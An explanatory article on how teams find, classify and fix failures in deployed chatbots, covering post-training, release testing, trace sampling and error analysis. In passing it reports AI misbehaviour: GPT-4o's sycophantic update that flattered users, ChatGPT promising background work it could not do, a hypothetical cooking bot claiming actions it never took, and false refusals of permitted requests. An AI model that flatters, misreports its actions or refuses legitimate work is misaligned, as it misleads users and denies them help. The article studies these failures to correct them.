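# Diagnosing and fixing failures in deployed conversational language models

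## How a conversational model is trained, released and judged

A conversational language model is a computer program that reads what a person has typed and writes a reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are familiar examples. A company deploys a model when it opens it to the public, and users then send it requests that no test contained. Some of the replies are false, repetitive, preachy or in a language the user did not choose, and a few are dangerous. Finding bad replies, working out why they occur and correcting the model is a routine part of running a chatbot, though companies seldom describe it in public. Much of what outsiders know comes from accounts by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

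### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A conversational model is built around a neural network, which stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes how the network writes by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, adding that token, and predicting again from the longer text. The weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next, so a fault in them may give the same bad answer to any user who asks the relevant question. Only more training removes such a fault at the source.

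Users never interact with the weights alone, however. The operator adds a system prompt before the first message, with standing instructions about who the chatbot should be, what it should avoid and how long its answers should be. The model reads these instructions as part of the conversation, so one careless line can spoil answers that the same weights would otherwise get right. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes a period of poor answers in the company's coding tool to such a line, a changed default setting and a bug in context handling.

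Context is everything the model is given to work from as it writes, including earlier turns, files and search results. Space is limited, so software selects what to keep. Memory carries information from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* separates details that a user has asked ChatGPT to remember from information that the system draws out of past chats. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and acknowledges that saved memories go stale. In September, that note could lead to a wrong answer even if nothing is wrong with the model's weights.

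Serving software runs the network on large numbers of chips, directs each request to a server and picks each token from the probabilities that the network computes. Its failures can look like failures of the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a misconfiguration that occasionally gave high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the text. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Anthropic found the cause in its infrastructure, though someone who read only those conversations might well have blamed the training data.

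The remaining part is the filters, which check what goes into the main model or comes out of it. They are often separate AI models called classifiers. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on the same underlying model. Anthropic lifted the filters in some areas for the vetted users of Mythos 5, so the same question can get different answers from the two products even though the weights are the same. Anthropic set Fable's filters cautiously, knowing they would catch some harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. When a filter blocks Fable 5 from answering, an older model usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filters also check memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

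In an older and simpler case, a filter's action could easily be mistaken for the model's. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, ChatGPT broke off its answer in late 2024 whenever people asked about the name David Mayer. This looked like a refusal, but OpenAI explained that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

### Post-training, stage by stage

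Training begins with pre-training, in which the network learns to predict the text in a very large collection. The resulting model is good at continuing a passage but may not answer questions helpfully or truthfully. All later training is called post-training and is meant to shape how the model behaves. According to *WildTrace* (2026), modern post-training recipes typically involve supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

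Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The team collects prompts paired with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. People wrote these for early systems, but models now write many of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family behind its chatbots, still calls the method "supervised" even though a model produced many of the training targets. SFT is good at teaching a format or manner, but it requires a good answer for each prompt and doesn't directly show the model how a good answer differs from a slightly worse one.

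Preference pairs supply that contrast. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, which is usually easier than writing a good response. The choice of annotators matters a great deal because people who speak different languages or belong to different communities may prefer different answers. Türkoğlu recounts that OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study, an influential early demonstration of this kind of training, relied on about 40 labelers, most of them English speakers, and on data that was almost entirely in English.

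A chat model writes too many responses during training for people to judge each one, so a second model, called a reward model, scores them instead. It learns from preference pairs to give higher scores to the kind of response that annotators preferred. In one use of the reward model, called rejection sampling, the chat model writes several answers to a prompt, and engineers add the highest-scoring one to the SFT examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes this method as a source of SFT data. The reward model only approximates human judgment, and any bias it has learned will pass into the chat model.

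Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. It makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, while limiting how far the model drifts from a fixed earlier copy of itself. Because the model generates no new responses during this stage, training takes less computation, but the pairs may show mistakes the current model no longer makes. For Llama 3, Meta repeated the stages in rounds, using mainly the newest preference data, which came from the best models of the previous rounds.

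In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses, receives scores for them and learns to produce more of the kind that score well. The scores may come from a reward model, a check that an answer is correct or several signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer as signals, and says that their relative weight shapes the resulting model. Changing that balance can therefore change the chatbot's character even if each signal is sensible in itself.

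Post-training takes far less computation than pre-training. Türkoğlu reports that the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for RL, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3, the model it was built on. These figures exclude the cost of human labels. The small amount of computation is why a company can correct a chatbot repeatedly without building a new one. In about a year, OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, which was its main ChatGPT model at the time, and each involved new post-training.

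Each round can also make the model worse at some tasks. In the InstructGPT study, RL lowered scores on some public language tests. Mixing more ordinary text prediction into the training reversed part of the drop, but the model was still worse at translation, among other things. Regressions are cases or abilities that worked before a change and fail after it, and much of the testing before a release is a search for them.

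### Four kinds of evidence about a release

OpenAI's 2025 account describes the checks a candidate model went through before reaching ChatGPT's users. Other companies use the same kinds of checks.

Offline evaluations run the model on stored prompts and score the answers before any user sees them. They cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. A program can score an answer that has one correct form. For open-ended conversation, teams often use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade or label another model's responses. These tests are quick to repeat, but they can't detect problems that nobody thought to test for. A good result on one test may also be a poor guide to results on another. Türkoğlu cites an experiment in which training on selected conversations raised a model's conversation score, as judged by GPT-4, but hardly changed its score on a knowledge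 test.

Expert hands-on testing is a less formal check in which experienced staff talk with the candidate model and report how it behaves. OpenAI informally calls this "vibe checks". Testers can notice an odd tone or a new habit that no existing test measures, but their unease is hard to weigh against good scores.

Safety evaluations test whether the model causes harm, and a bad result can stop a launch. In 2025, OpenAI's safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users, but also tested how the model answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. For the most capable models, they include red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

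An A/B test comes last because it exposes real users to the new model. The company randomly assigns a small share of users to the new version and compares their behaviour with that of people who still have the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and patterns of use. Because assignment is random, the company can reasonably attribute a difference to the model, but whether that difference is an improvement depends on what the company measured.

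In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that proved sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Before the release, the offline evaluations had looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, though some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and users' approval was poor evidence against it because sycophancy pleases users. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days of launching it.

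### Failures, failure modes and defects

A failure is a single response, or a stretch of conversation, that falls short of what the team wants from the model. One example is a chatbot replying in English to someone who wrote in Hindi.

One such reply may be an accident. If more turn up, the team can define a failure mode, which is a named type of failure defined clearly enough that two people would label the same cases. "Wrong language" is too vague, because it leaves unclear how to treat Hindi in Latin letters, which is common online, or a student who asks in Hindi for a sentence in English. A workable definition might count any reply in a language other than the one the user is writing in, unless the user asked for the switch.

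A defect is a failure mode together with the fault that produces it. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *CharacterFlywheel* that Meta's chatbots replied in English to Hindi prompts because the reward model was biased towards English responses to those prompts. A line in the system prompt telling the chatbot to use English could produce the same conversations, but it would be a different defect. An engineer could fix it in a minute by deleting the line, whereas fixing the biased reward model required new preference pairs.

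The example also shows why a team should not judge a release by its average score alone. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, 900 are in English and 100 in Hindi. The old model answers 720 of the English ones and 70 of the Hindi ones well, or 79% overall. The new model answers 756 and 50 well. The overall score rises to 80.6% because there are far more English conversations, even though the share of good answers in Hindi falls from 70% to 50%. Splitting the figures by language is not enough either, because between the last two versions of Meta's model, the share of replies in the user's own language rose for Hindi but fell for Hindi written in Latin letters.

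A group of users can get worse answers without sharing a language or any other trait that a team would think to check. One fault described in Anthropic's postmortem at first sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. Some users therefore got repeated bad answers while most noticed nothing, and the reports Anthropic received seemed to contradict one another.

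### The cycle of improvement

Diagnosing and fixing failures is a cycle in which a team collects conversations, reads them, names the failures, counts them, traces each to its cause, changes the training or the surrounding system, tests the result and releases it. Meta calls its version CharacterFlywheel, and in March 2026 Nie and colleagues published an account of it that is unusually complete for a commercial product. The models served social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where people create AI characters and talk with them for entertainment and company. The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, and produced 15 versions from January 2024 on, seven before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and eight after it.

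Meta's aim was engagement, roughly how many people use the characters and how much. No training method can optimize engagement directly, because no formula connects a model's weights to a person's decision to come back the next day, so Meta had to use reward models as a proxy. Engagement is a natural goal for an entertainment product but a doubtful one for a chatbot that gives medical advice. A team with another purpose could keep the steps of the cycle but would have to choose a different target.

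The team collected conversations from an internal tool, where contractors, researchers and content specialists talked with each new version of the model, and from the public product, which generated millions of real exchanges. A trace is the full record of one conversation, including the system prompt, both sides' turns and any tool use. There were too many traces for people to read them all, so software removed private and unsafe material, thinned out near-duplicates and balanced the rest by language, purpose and length.

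Annotators then read the character's description, the conversation so far and the latest response. They answered set questions about the response, ranked it against an alternative or rewrote it. The questions changed as new failures appeared, but two stayed throughout because they covered the failures the team saw most often. One asked about false refusals, in which the model declines a request it should have answered. The other asked about "templated" responses, which repeat a stock phrase or pattern.

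To count failures, the team had each version answer prompts held out from the training data, and a simple rule or an LLM judge labelled the answers. A failure mode's prevalence is the share of responses, conversations or users in which it occurs. Comparing prevalence across versions shows whether a problem is growing.

To find the cause of a habit such as long replies or too many emoji, Nie and colleagues examined the model's output after each training stage (SFT, DPO and RL) to see which one had introduced it. They also compared the preferred and rejected responses in their training pairs. If annotators' choices happen to correlate with a superficial feature, the reward model may learn to reward that feature.

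The change was a new round of post-training. The reward models were trained on new annotations, and examples targeting particular failure modes were added to the SFT data. A short DPO stage was meant to fix urgent safety and style problems, and RL then trained the model to increase engagement. The candidate models were evaluated with benchmarks, side-by-side human comparisons, automated safety checks and red teaming. An A/B test followed, usually with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old for a week.

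The next round began after release. A corrected model makes different mistakes from the one it replaces, so conversations with the old version gradually become less useful for finding what needs fixing. Meta therefore rebuilt its rejection-sampling data from recent traffic with each update.

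## Finding failures in real conversations

Meta's chatbots produced millions of exchanges, and a careful reader gets through perhaps a few hundred a week. A team therefore has to choose which to read, and that choice limits which failures it can find. If it reads only conversations in which users complained, for instance, it will miss wrong answers that users believed.

### Drawing a sample

The simplest method is random sampling, which gives every conversation the same chance of selection. The sample resembles the traffic as a whole and can contain problems that nobody thought to look for. Readers describe these problems in free-form notes, a practice researchers call open coding. Random sampling works poorly for rare failures. In *OBLIQ-Bench*, Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) used language models to label failures in 507,729 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of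 people's exchanges with ChatGPT. They ended up with an average of about 30 examples of each of 40 specific kinds of failure. At that rate, someone reading at random would need to read roughly 17,000 conversations, on average, to find one example of a given kind.

A random sample of conversations also gives the most weight to the people who chat the most. If a fault repeatedly affects a few users, as Anthropic's routing fault did, a team may do better to sample users at random and read several conversations from each.

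Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, such as languages, and draws a chosen number of conversations from each. If 1% of conversations are in Hindi, a random sample of 500 will contain about five of them, too few to show much. A stratified sample can include 100. The groups then no longer appear in their real proportions, so the team has to weight each one by its share of traffic before estimating how common a failure is overall.

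Many conversations are nearly the same, because thousands of people open with the same greeting or request. Text embeddings help find these repeats. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Nie and colleagues computed embeddings for Meta's traffic, clustered the prompts and discarded many of those with similar embeddings. This saves reading time, but the smaller sample no longer shows how common a request is. It can also lose failures, since two people may send almost the same prompt and only one may get a bad answer.

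Meta then adjusted what remained. At least 10% of the sample had to be first turns, because the first reply shapes a user's impression of the product. No character could account for more than 3% of the conversations, because a few popular ones might otherwise have crowded out the rest. Meta matched the mix of languages, conversation lengths and user purposes (such as romantic role-play or making an image) either to real traffic or to targets it did not publish.

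Meta used the sample for training as well as diagnosis, so not every selection rule suits a search for failures. One rule favoured prompts that the model understood and answered well, because these gave a clearer training signal. A team looking for failures would want prompts that the model misunderstood or answered badly.

Another rule was to choose difficult prompts. Nie and colleagues had the model answer each prompt several times and chose the prompts whose responses varied most in their reward model scores. They found that longer conversations tended to score lower whatever their difficulty, and that picking the prompts with the lowest scores gave them four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. Choosing by variation finds prompts that the model sometimes gets wrong, but it may miss prompts that the model gets wrong every time, since their scores may vary little.

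### How users react

Users' reactions can point to conversations worth reading, and chatbot builders have tried to learn from these reactions for years. In 2019, Hancock and colleagues extracted training data from a deployed chatbot's conversations, and in 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot meant to keep learning from its users.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one response, so a team can easily sort responses by it. But it gives no reason, and many people never press either button. Users may also approve of a conversation that partly failed. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 college students to submit ChatGPT conversations with a rating out of five and a note on how each had gone. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave the conversation a 4, but noted that ChatGPT had been inaccurate about 10% of the time.

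Regenerating means asking for another answer to the same prompt. It suggests that the first answer disappointed the user if the prompt was a factual question, but a user who requested a poem or a picture may just want several versions to choose from. In both cases, the team can compare the two responses.

When a user rephrases a request, the model may have misunderstood it. Misunderstandings accounted for 15 of the 45 failures that Ojewale and colleagues identified in the student study, more than any other type. They found failures in 30.0% of conversations with a follow-up message and in 12.0% of those without. Differences between tasks may explain part of that gap, because coding conversations had the highest rate of follow-ups and also failed unusually often. Most conversations with follow-ups still succeeded, so a follow-up is a reason to review a conversation but doesn't establish that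 the model failed.

Leaving is harder to interpret, since people leave both when they have what they need and when they give up. One student stopped because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting". Meta treated it as a good sign if the user wrote again within ten minutes, which makes sense for a product that people use for companionship. For an assistant that helps with work, another message could instead be a sign of failure. In the student study, failed conversations averaged about six user messages and successful ones about three.

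A complaint in the next message is often the most useful reaction, because the user may explain what went wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, to delete some data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and reported that all the data was gone.

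Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several such reactions, hoping to reward the chatbot for responses users would like. They found four biases, all of which could also mislead a team that ranked conversations by users' reactions.

Feedback often comes late. Users tended not to give a thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, but to give one to the concrete answer that followed. If a traveller asks for an itinerary and the chatbot first asks for the dates, that question may improve the itinerary, but only the itinerary gets the thumbs-up. Models trained on thumbs feedback favoured wordy responses over clarifying questions.

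Thumbs-up ratings also cluster at the end of conversations, where people say thanks and good night. A model trained on these ratings can learn to flatter users for approval, which was the fault in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. If image requests drew more thumbs-down, a model could predict the reaction by recognizing an image request, without judging the picture. Image requests would then be overrepresented relative to role-play for a team that read only thumbs-down conversations.

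The trained models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest response. A user who has just enjoyed a good story, for instance, may give a thumbs-up to the dull reply that follows it.

Meta used only two of the signals, the thumbs-up and whether the user continued, and only as extra scores when choosing responses for SFT.

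### Having a model read the reactions

Users may grow upset or discouraged without pressing a button or complaining. In work for OpenAI, Sheahan used reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) to look for such changes across whole conversations. The models search past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data. When a user's mood gets worse, a model considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. It writes a diagnosis that quotes the conversation as evidence and describes the apparent effect on the user. Models then group the diagnoses by theme and summarize them. Nobody tells the models which failures to look for, so they can find kinds that OpenAI has no test for.

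Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one of them, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and kept giving delivery times while the user waited for hours. In another, it ended almost every message for eight turns by asking whether to go ahead, instead of taking the obvious next step. Someone reading any one of those messages alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

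To check the diagnoses, Sheahan compared them across models. They matched what OpenAI already knew. For example, GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. Sheahan also tested three reasoning models as judges on conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 was best at balancing finding real problems with avoiding false alarms, followed by o3 and then o1. GPT-5's severity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 7, were also closest to the experts'.

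That test set contained a larger share of problems than real traffic does, so the same judge would raise more false alarms in real traffic for each real problem it found. The doubled rate of violations also helps only modestly in choosing which conversations to read. If 2% of other conversations contained a violation, only 4% of those with a worsening mood would.

A user's mood can worsen for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and the judge's explanation is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. The judge found one of the published examples partly by luck. A user had asked ChatGPT to rewrite messages begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, and the judge flagged the conversation because those messages described the user's distress.

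The method is weakest at finding failures that please users. A user who receives flattery or a plausible falsehood has no reason to get upset, so this kind of search would probably have missed much of the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. Sheahan reports that the judges found some problems that users seemed not to notice, but the search still started from conversations in which the user's mood worsened.

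### Searching for more examples of a rare failure

Once a team has found a serious failure, it wants more examples, both to learn when the failure occurs and to replay later with a corrected model. Having a reasoning model read all the traffic would be expensive, so a cheaper model can narrow the search first. OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify the data most worth evaluating for safety.

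A search like this runs in rounds. The team computes an embedding for every conversation and collects a few known examples of the failure, along with some ordinary conversations. It then fits a logistic classifier to these examples. The classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into the probability that the conversation contains the failure. It can score millions of conversations with little compute. A reasoning model reads the highest scorers and marks those that contain the failure, and the team refits the classifier with the new labels.

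Suppose 100 conversations in a million contain the failure. Reading 1,000 at random would most likely turn up none. If the classifier places half the failures among its top 1,000, reading those will turn up 50.

Social media companies face the same problem with posts that break their rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar combination at Pinterest to learn which of these posts users saw, as well as which they reported.

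A classifier tends to return cases that resemble its starting examples. If all the known examples of dangerous medical advice concern drug doses, it may never find dangerous advice about fasting. OpenAI raises a related concern that tests built around known bad behaviours over-represent contexts in which those behaviours have already occurred. Adding random conversations to each round gives the team some chance of finding failures unlike the known examples.

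### Failures that the wording does not show

Searching by embedding works only if the failure affects the embedding, and often it hardly does. For example, a user may ask for answers without bullet points, and the model may comply for three turns before going back to bullets. If neither of them mentions the lapse, a search for broken formatting rules has little to match, since most of the text is about something else.

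Tchuindjo and colleagues tested how well search systems find errors in WildChat conversations. A small model read every conversation in their set and flagged 14,743 (2.9%) as containing an error. A larger model merged the error descriptions into types, wrote 40 search queries and rechecked the matches. The researchers then ran seven search systems on those queries and scored the top ten results from 0 to 1, with more credit for matching conversations near the top. Keyword search scored 0.006. The best system, in which GPT-5.2 ran four rounds of searching and reading, scored 0.108.

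GPT-5.2 scored 0.435 when ranking a pool of candidate conversations that always included the correct ones. It could often recognize a failure when it read one, but the search systems seldom found the right conversation. The higher score overstates what a team could achieve, because a real search can't guarantee that the pool includes the correct conversations. GPT-5, a closely related model, had also helped decide which conversations were correct.

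The benchmark's construction suggests it would be better to have a cheap model read every conversation once and describe what went wrong, and then to search those descriptions. But on the benchmark's mathematics task, descriptions written before anyone knew the query gave only 23–35% of the improvement that came from descriptions tailored to the task. Tchuindjo and colleagues did not test trained classifiers, which may beat a plain search because they learn which parts of an embedding matter, though they can't use information the embedding lacks.

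Some failures can't be found by reading the conversation alone, because only the user knows what the answer was for. Ojewale and colleagues therefore built a browser extension that stored each student's purpose, rating and comments with the full conversation. Of 194 usable conversations, the 45 that contained a failure had a mean rating of 3.02, compared with 4.54 for the rest. The researchers could recognize most failures only when they read the conversation alongside the student's note. One student asked for 25 reputable sources and found only four of them useful. Another noticed that some section numbers came from an older edition of a text. Someone reading only the conversations could easily have thought both answers were good.

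The gap in ratings was partly built into the study, because the researchers counted a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated one. This rule also excluded failures that the students never noticed. The students also chose which conversations to submit. The individual cases are therefore better evidence than the averages. Even with the notes, the researchers could not tell what had gone wrong in 11 of the 45. They propose adding a random sample of conversations in future. A company could do something similar by asking a few randomly chosen users what they wanted and whether they got it.

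### Limits on reading conversations

People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and work, so reading their conversations is an intrusion even when it improves the product. Meta uses rules and models to remove identifying details from its traffic before annotators see it. Sheahan used only conversations that users' settings made available and redacted direct quotations from the published examples. Ojewale and colleagues told students not to submit sensitive conversations and let them delete their submissions at any time.

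These protections also limit which failures a team can find. Meta's filter removes unsafe material along with private details, so the team needs another way to find safety failures. Users who refuse to share their data may have different problems from those who agree. Removing names can also hide the cause of a failure. ChatGPT kept breaking off its answers because of the name David Mayer, and a reader who saw a blank in place of the name could not have worked that out.

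Public conversations can partly replace private ones. OpenAI found that the rates of undesirable behaviour in WildChat predicted the rates in its own traffic surprisingly well, across categories whose frequencies differed by a factor of up to about 10,000. A company could therefore search public data first, then search its users' conversations for failures the public data lacks. Public data may be a much worse match for products with other kinds of users, such as Meta's role-playing characters.

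## Sorting failures into named types

Before a team can decide what to fix first, it needs to know which bad conversations share a problem, because ten complaints may describe ten problems or just one. To find out, teams borrow a method that qualitative researchers use to identify common themes in interviews. Husain and Shankar (2025) describe a version for chatbots and other AI products in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*.

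### From notes to counts

In open coding, someone who knows the product well reads about 100 traces and writes a short note on anything that seems wrong. The reader starts without a list of categories, since a list would draw attention to the failures already on it. In the next step, axial coding, the reader groups similar notes and names each group as a type of failure. The reader then defines each type, rereads every trace to mark which types it contains, and counts the marks.

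Suppose the product is a cooking chatbot. The reader finds nothing wrong in 90 traces and writes these notes on the other ten:

| Trace | Note | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Said no nuts at the start, third recipe has almonds | Ignores a requirement |
| 11 | Says it saved the shopping list, no tool call | Claims an action it didn't take |
| 17 | Asked how long to boil eggs, got the whole recipe again | Repeats the recipe |
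| 23 | Vegetarian plan, chicken stock on Thursday | Ignores a requirement |
| 38 | "Your timer is set." There is no timer | Claims an action it didn't take |
| 42 | Back to cups after user asked for grams | Ignores a requirement |
| 56 | Asked if oil can replace butter, full recipe with one word changed | Repeats the recipe |
| 61 | Says it emailed the plan, can't send email | Claims an action it didn't take |
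| 79 | Wanted dinner for two, quantities are for six | Ignores a requirement |
| 93 | User said thanks, got the recipe a third time | Repeats the recipe |

Sorting the notes by what the chatbot did puts almonds, chicken stock, cups and portions in one group, which makes sense if one change to the training might correct them all. Sorting by subject would have put almonds and chicken stock under "diet" and cups and portions under "quantities".

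The names still need definitions. "Ignores a requirement" might mean that a response conflicts with something the user asked for in an earlier message. That would exclude trace 79, where the user mentioned two people in the same message, so the reader widens the definition to cover the latest message too. The definition also needs an exception for users who change their minds, such as someone who rules out nuts for a guest and later asks for an almond cake.

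On the second reading, the reader answers three yes-or-no questions about each trace. Yes-or-no types are easier to define clearly than grades from 1 to 5, as Strick van Linschoten (2025) explains in *Error analysis to find failure modes*, a set of notes from the course. The second reading also turns up cases missing from the reader's notes. In trace 11, for example, the reader might have spotted the unsaved shopping list and then overlooked a peanut sauce for the user who can't eat peanuts. The final counts could be seven ignored requirements, three false claims and five repeated recipes.

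According to Strick van Linschoten's notes, the first reading of 100 traces takes about an hour. That is about 36 seconds per trace, which is enough time to read a question and a short answer but not a long conversation.

### Noting only the first failure

Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note just the first failure in each trace, because one mistake often causes others. If a travel chatbot gets the date wrong, the flights, the hotel and the weather forecast will all be wrong too, and noting all four errors would count one problem four times. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule but have a language model read each wrong answer and record its first major error.

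The rule undercounts failures that tend to come late. Suppose a chatbot ignores a requirement in 20 of 100 conversations, but 12 of the 20 contain an earlier, unrelated failure. The notes will include only eight ignored requirements. If the team fixes the earlier failures, the next set of notes will include 20, even though the chatbot ignores requirements no more often than before. Marking every trace for every named type solves this for those types. But a failure that nearly always follows another may never get a name, so Husain and Shankar also suggest noting all the independent failures if there is time.

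The first failure may also be harmless. A chatbot can misunderstand a question, accept a correction and then give a good answer. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), which deals with AI agents that carry out long tasks, therefore has the reader find the first failure and then look ahead for evidence that the agent resolved it. If the agent did, the reader moves on to the next failure. The first unresolved failure counts as the root cause.

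*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that early slips often matter little. Three language models rated how relevant each turn was to the outcome of failed conversations about customer support, booking appointments and donating to charity. They rated only 5–9% of turns as highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, 59–84% of the way through the conversation. But a late turn may be where an early mistake became apparent, as with the spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows.

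Some failures have more than one starting point. *SIRCA* (2026), another method for agents, can identify several steps as root causes, and needs an extra stage to pick one when a benchmark requires a single answer. For a chatbot team, a note with two turn numbers is usually enough.

### Whether 100 traces are enough

skills.sh's *Error Analysis* (2026), a set of instructions for AI assistants, describes 100 traces as roughly the point where new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. According to Strick van Linschoten, Husain told the course that 100 was just a "magic number" to get people started. Neither source cites data, but the arithmetic is simple. If a failure mode occurs in a share *p* of traces, a random sample of *n* traces will miss it completely with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure mode in 1% of traces and a sample of 100, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

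| Share of traces with the failure | Missed by 30 traces | Missed by 100 | Missed by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 67% |

A hundred traces will almost certainly reveal any failure that affects one conversation in 20. They are a poor way to find a failure that affects one in 100, because it has a 74% chance of appearing at most once, and a single example is rarely enough to define a type.

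The argument for the rule is that the method targets common failures and that teams repeat it. Husain and Shankar (2025) acknowledge in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* that a small random batch can miss rare cases. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) suggests reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week between cycles. After four cycles of 100 traces, the chance of having missed a failure that occurs in 1% of traces falls to about 2%, if its rate stays the same. Repetition won't help much with dangerous answers that occur once in 10,000 conversations, so a team has to search for those directly.

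The current advice also requires a person to read fewer than 100 traces. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend annotating at least 30 traces by hand, then asking an AI agent to search the rest of the pool for similar failures. Because the agent looks for failures like those already described, it is more likely to miss a new type than a person reading all 100 would be. A failure type that occurs in 5% of traces has a 21% chance of not appearing in 30 traces and a 0.6% chance of not appearing in 100, so the chance of missing it could be anywhere between those figures.

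Husain and Shankar recommend continuing past 100 traces until new ones stop revealing new failure types or changing old ones, a point qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. This is sensible, but a short run without surprises is weak evidence of saturation, because a failure that occurs in 5% of traces will be absent from 30 traces in a row about a fifth of the time.

### What makes a type useful

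A useful failure type is narrow. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model described as "weak on math" may be choosing the wrong equation, making arithmetic errors or leaving out the units. Training examples that correct one of these problems may not help with the others. But if types are too narrow, and a team has 60 of them, it will have too few examples of each to compare. Failures with more serious consequences may also need their own type. The cooking team might separate ignored allergies from other ignored requirements, because suggesting almonds to an allergic user can put them in hospital, unlike giving measurements in cups.

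A type should also describe something a reader can see in the trace, so "claims an action it didn't take" is a suitable type but "doesn't care about the user" is not. A reader can check the first by comparing the model's claim with the record of tool calls.

The name also shouldn't assume a cause. Labelling the Thai characters in Claude's answers "contaminated training data" would have sent engineers away from the serving software, where the fault was. According to Strick van Linschoten's notes, readers should leave causes aside at this stage. Anyone with a theory about the cause can put it in a separate column.

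A failure type should suggest what kind of fix to look for, which a type called "unhelpful" doesn't do. If a cooking chatbot claims to have sent emails, the team could add an email tool, tell the model in the system prompt that it has none, or train it to admit that it can't send them.

### Lists made in advance

A published list of types saves work and lets a team compare its model with others. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built one, ErrorAtlas, from about 7,000 wrong answers that 83 models gave on 35 datasets. A language model identified what a correct answer to each question required, often using other models' correct answers, and labelled the first major error in each wrong answer. It then merged the labels into 17 types. Logical errors were the most common, followed by answers that left out something the question required. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues think researchers have neglected these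 omissions.

Inappropriate refusals ranked 14th in ErrorAtlas, but false refusals were among the failures that Meta's team saw most often in its social chatbots. Templated replies were another, and ErrorAtlas has no type for them. It comes from benchmark questions, where a stock phrase does no harm if the answer is right. A team that relied on it for a companion chatbot would have had no type under which to record one of its main problems.

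Types drawn from a product's own traces fit better but change as the team learns. If the team redefines "ignored requirement" in April, a rise in its rate from 4% to 7% may come from the new definition alone. A reasonable compromise is to keep a stable list with an "other" category and read whatever collects there. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) shows why that category is necessary. It drew six types of failure from real conversations, then used a language model to label 1,875 other conversations and test how much the six covered. Some problems fit none of the six because they had little to do with keeping track of a long conversation. The sample came from conversations that a filter had already marked as likely failures, so it can't show how common any type is in ordinary traffic.

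### Standards that change during grading

People's idea of a good response changes as they read. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals write tests for a language model that picked out names from 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs as good or bad and chose criteria for automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered those criteria only by grading. The researchers call this criteria drift.

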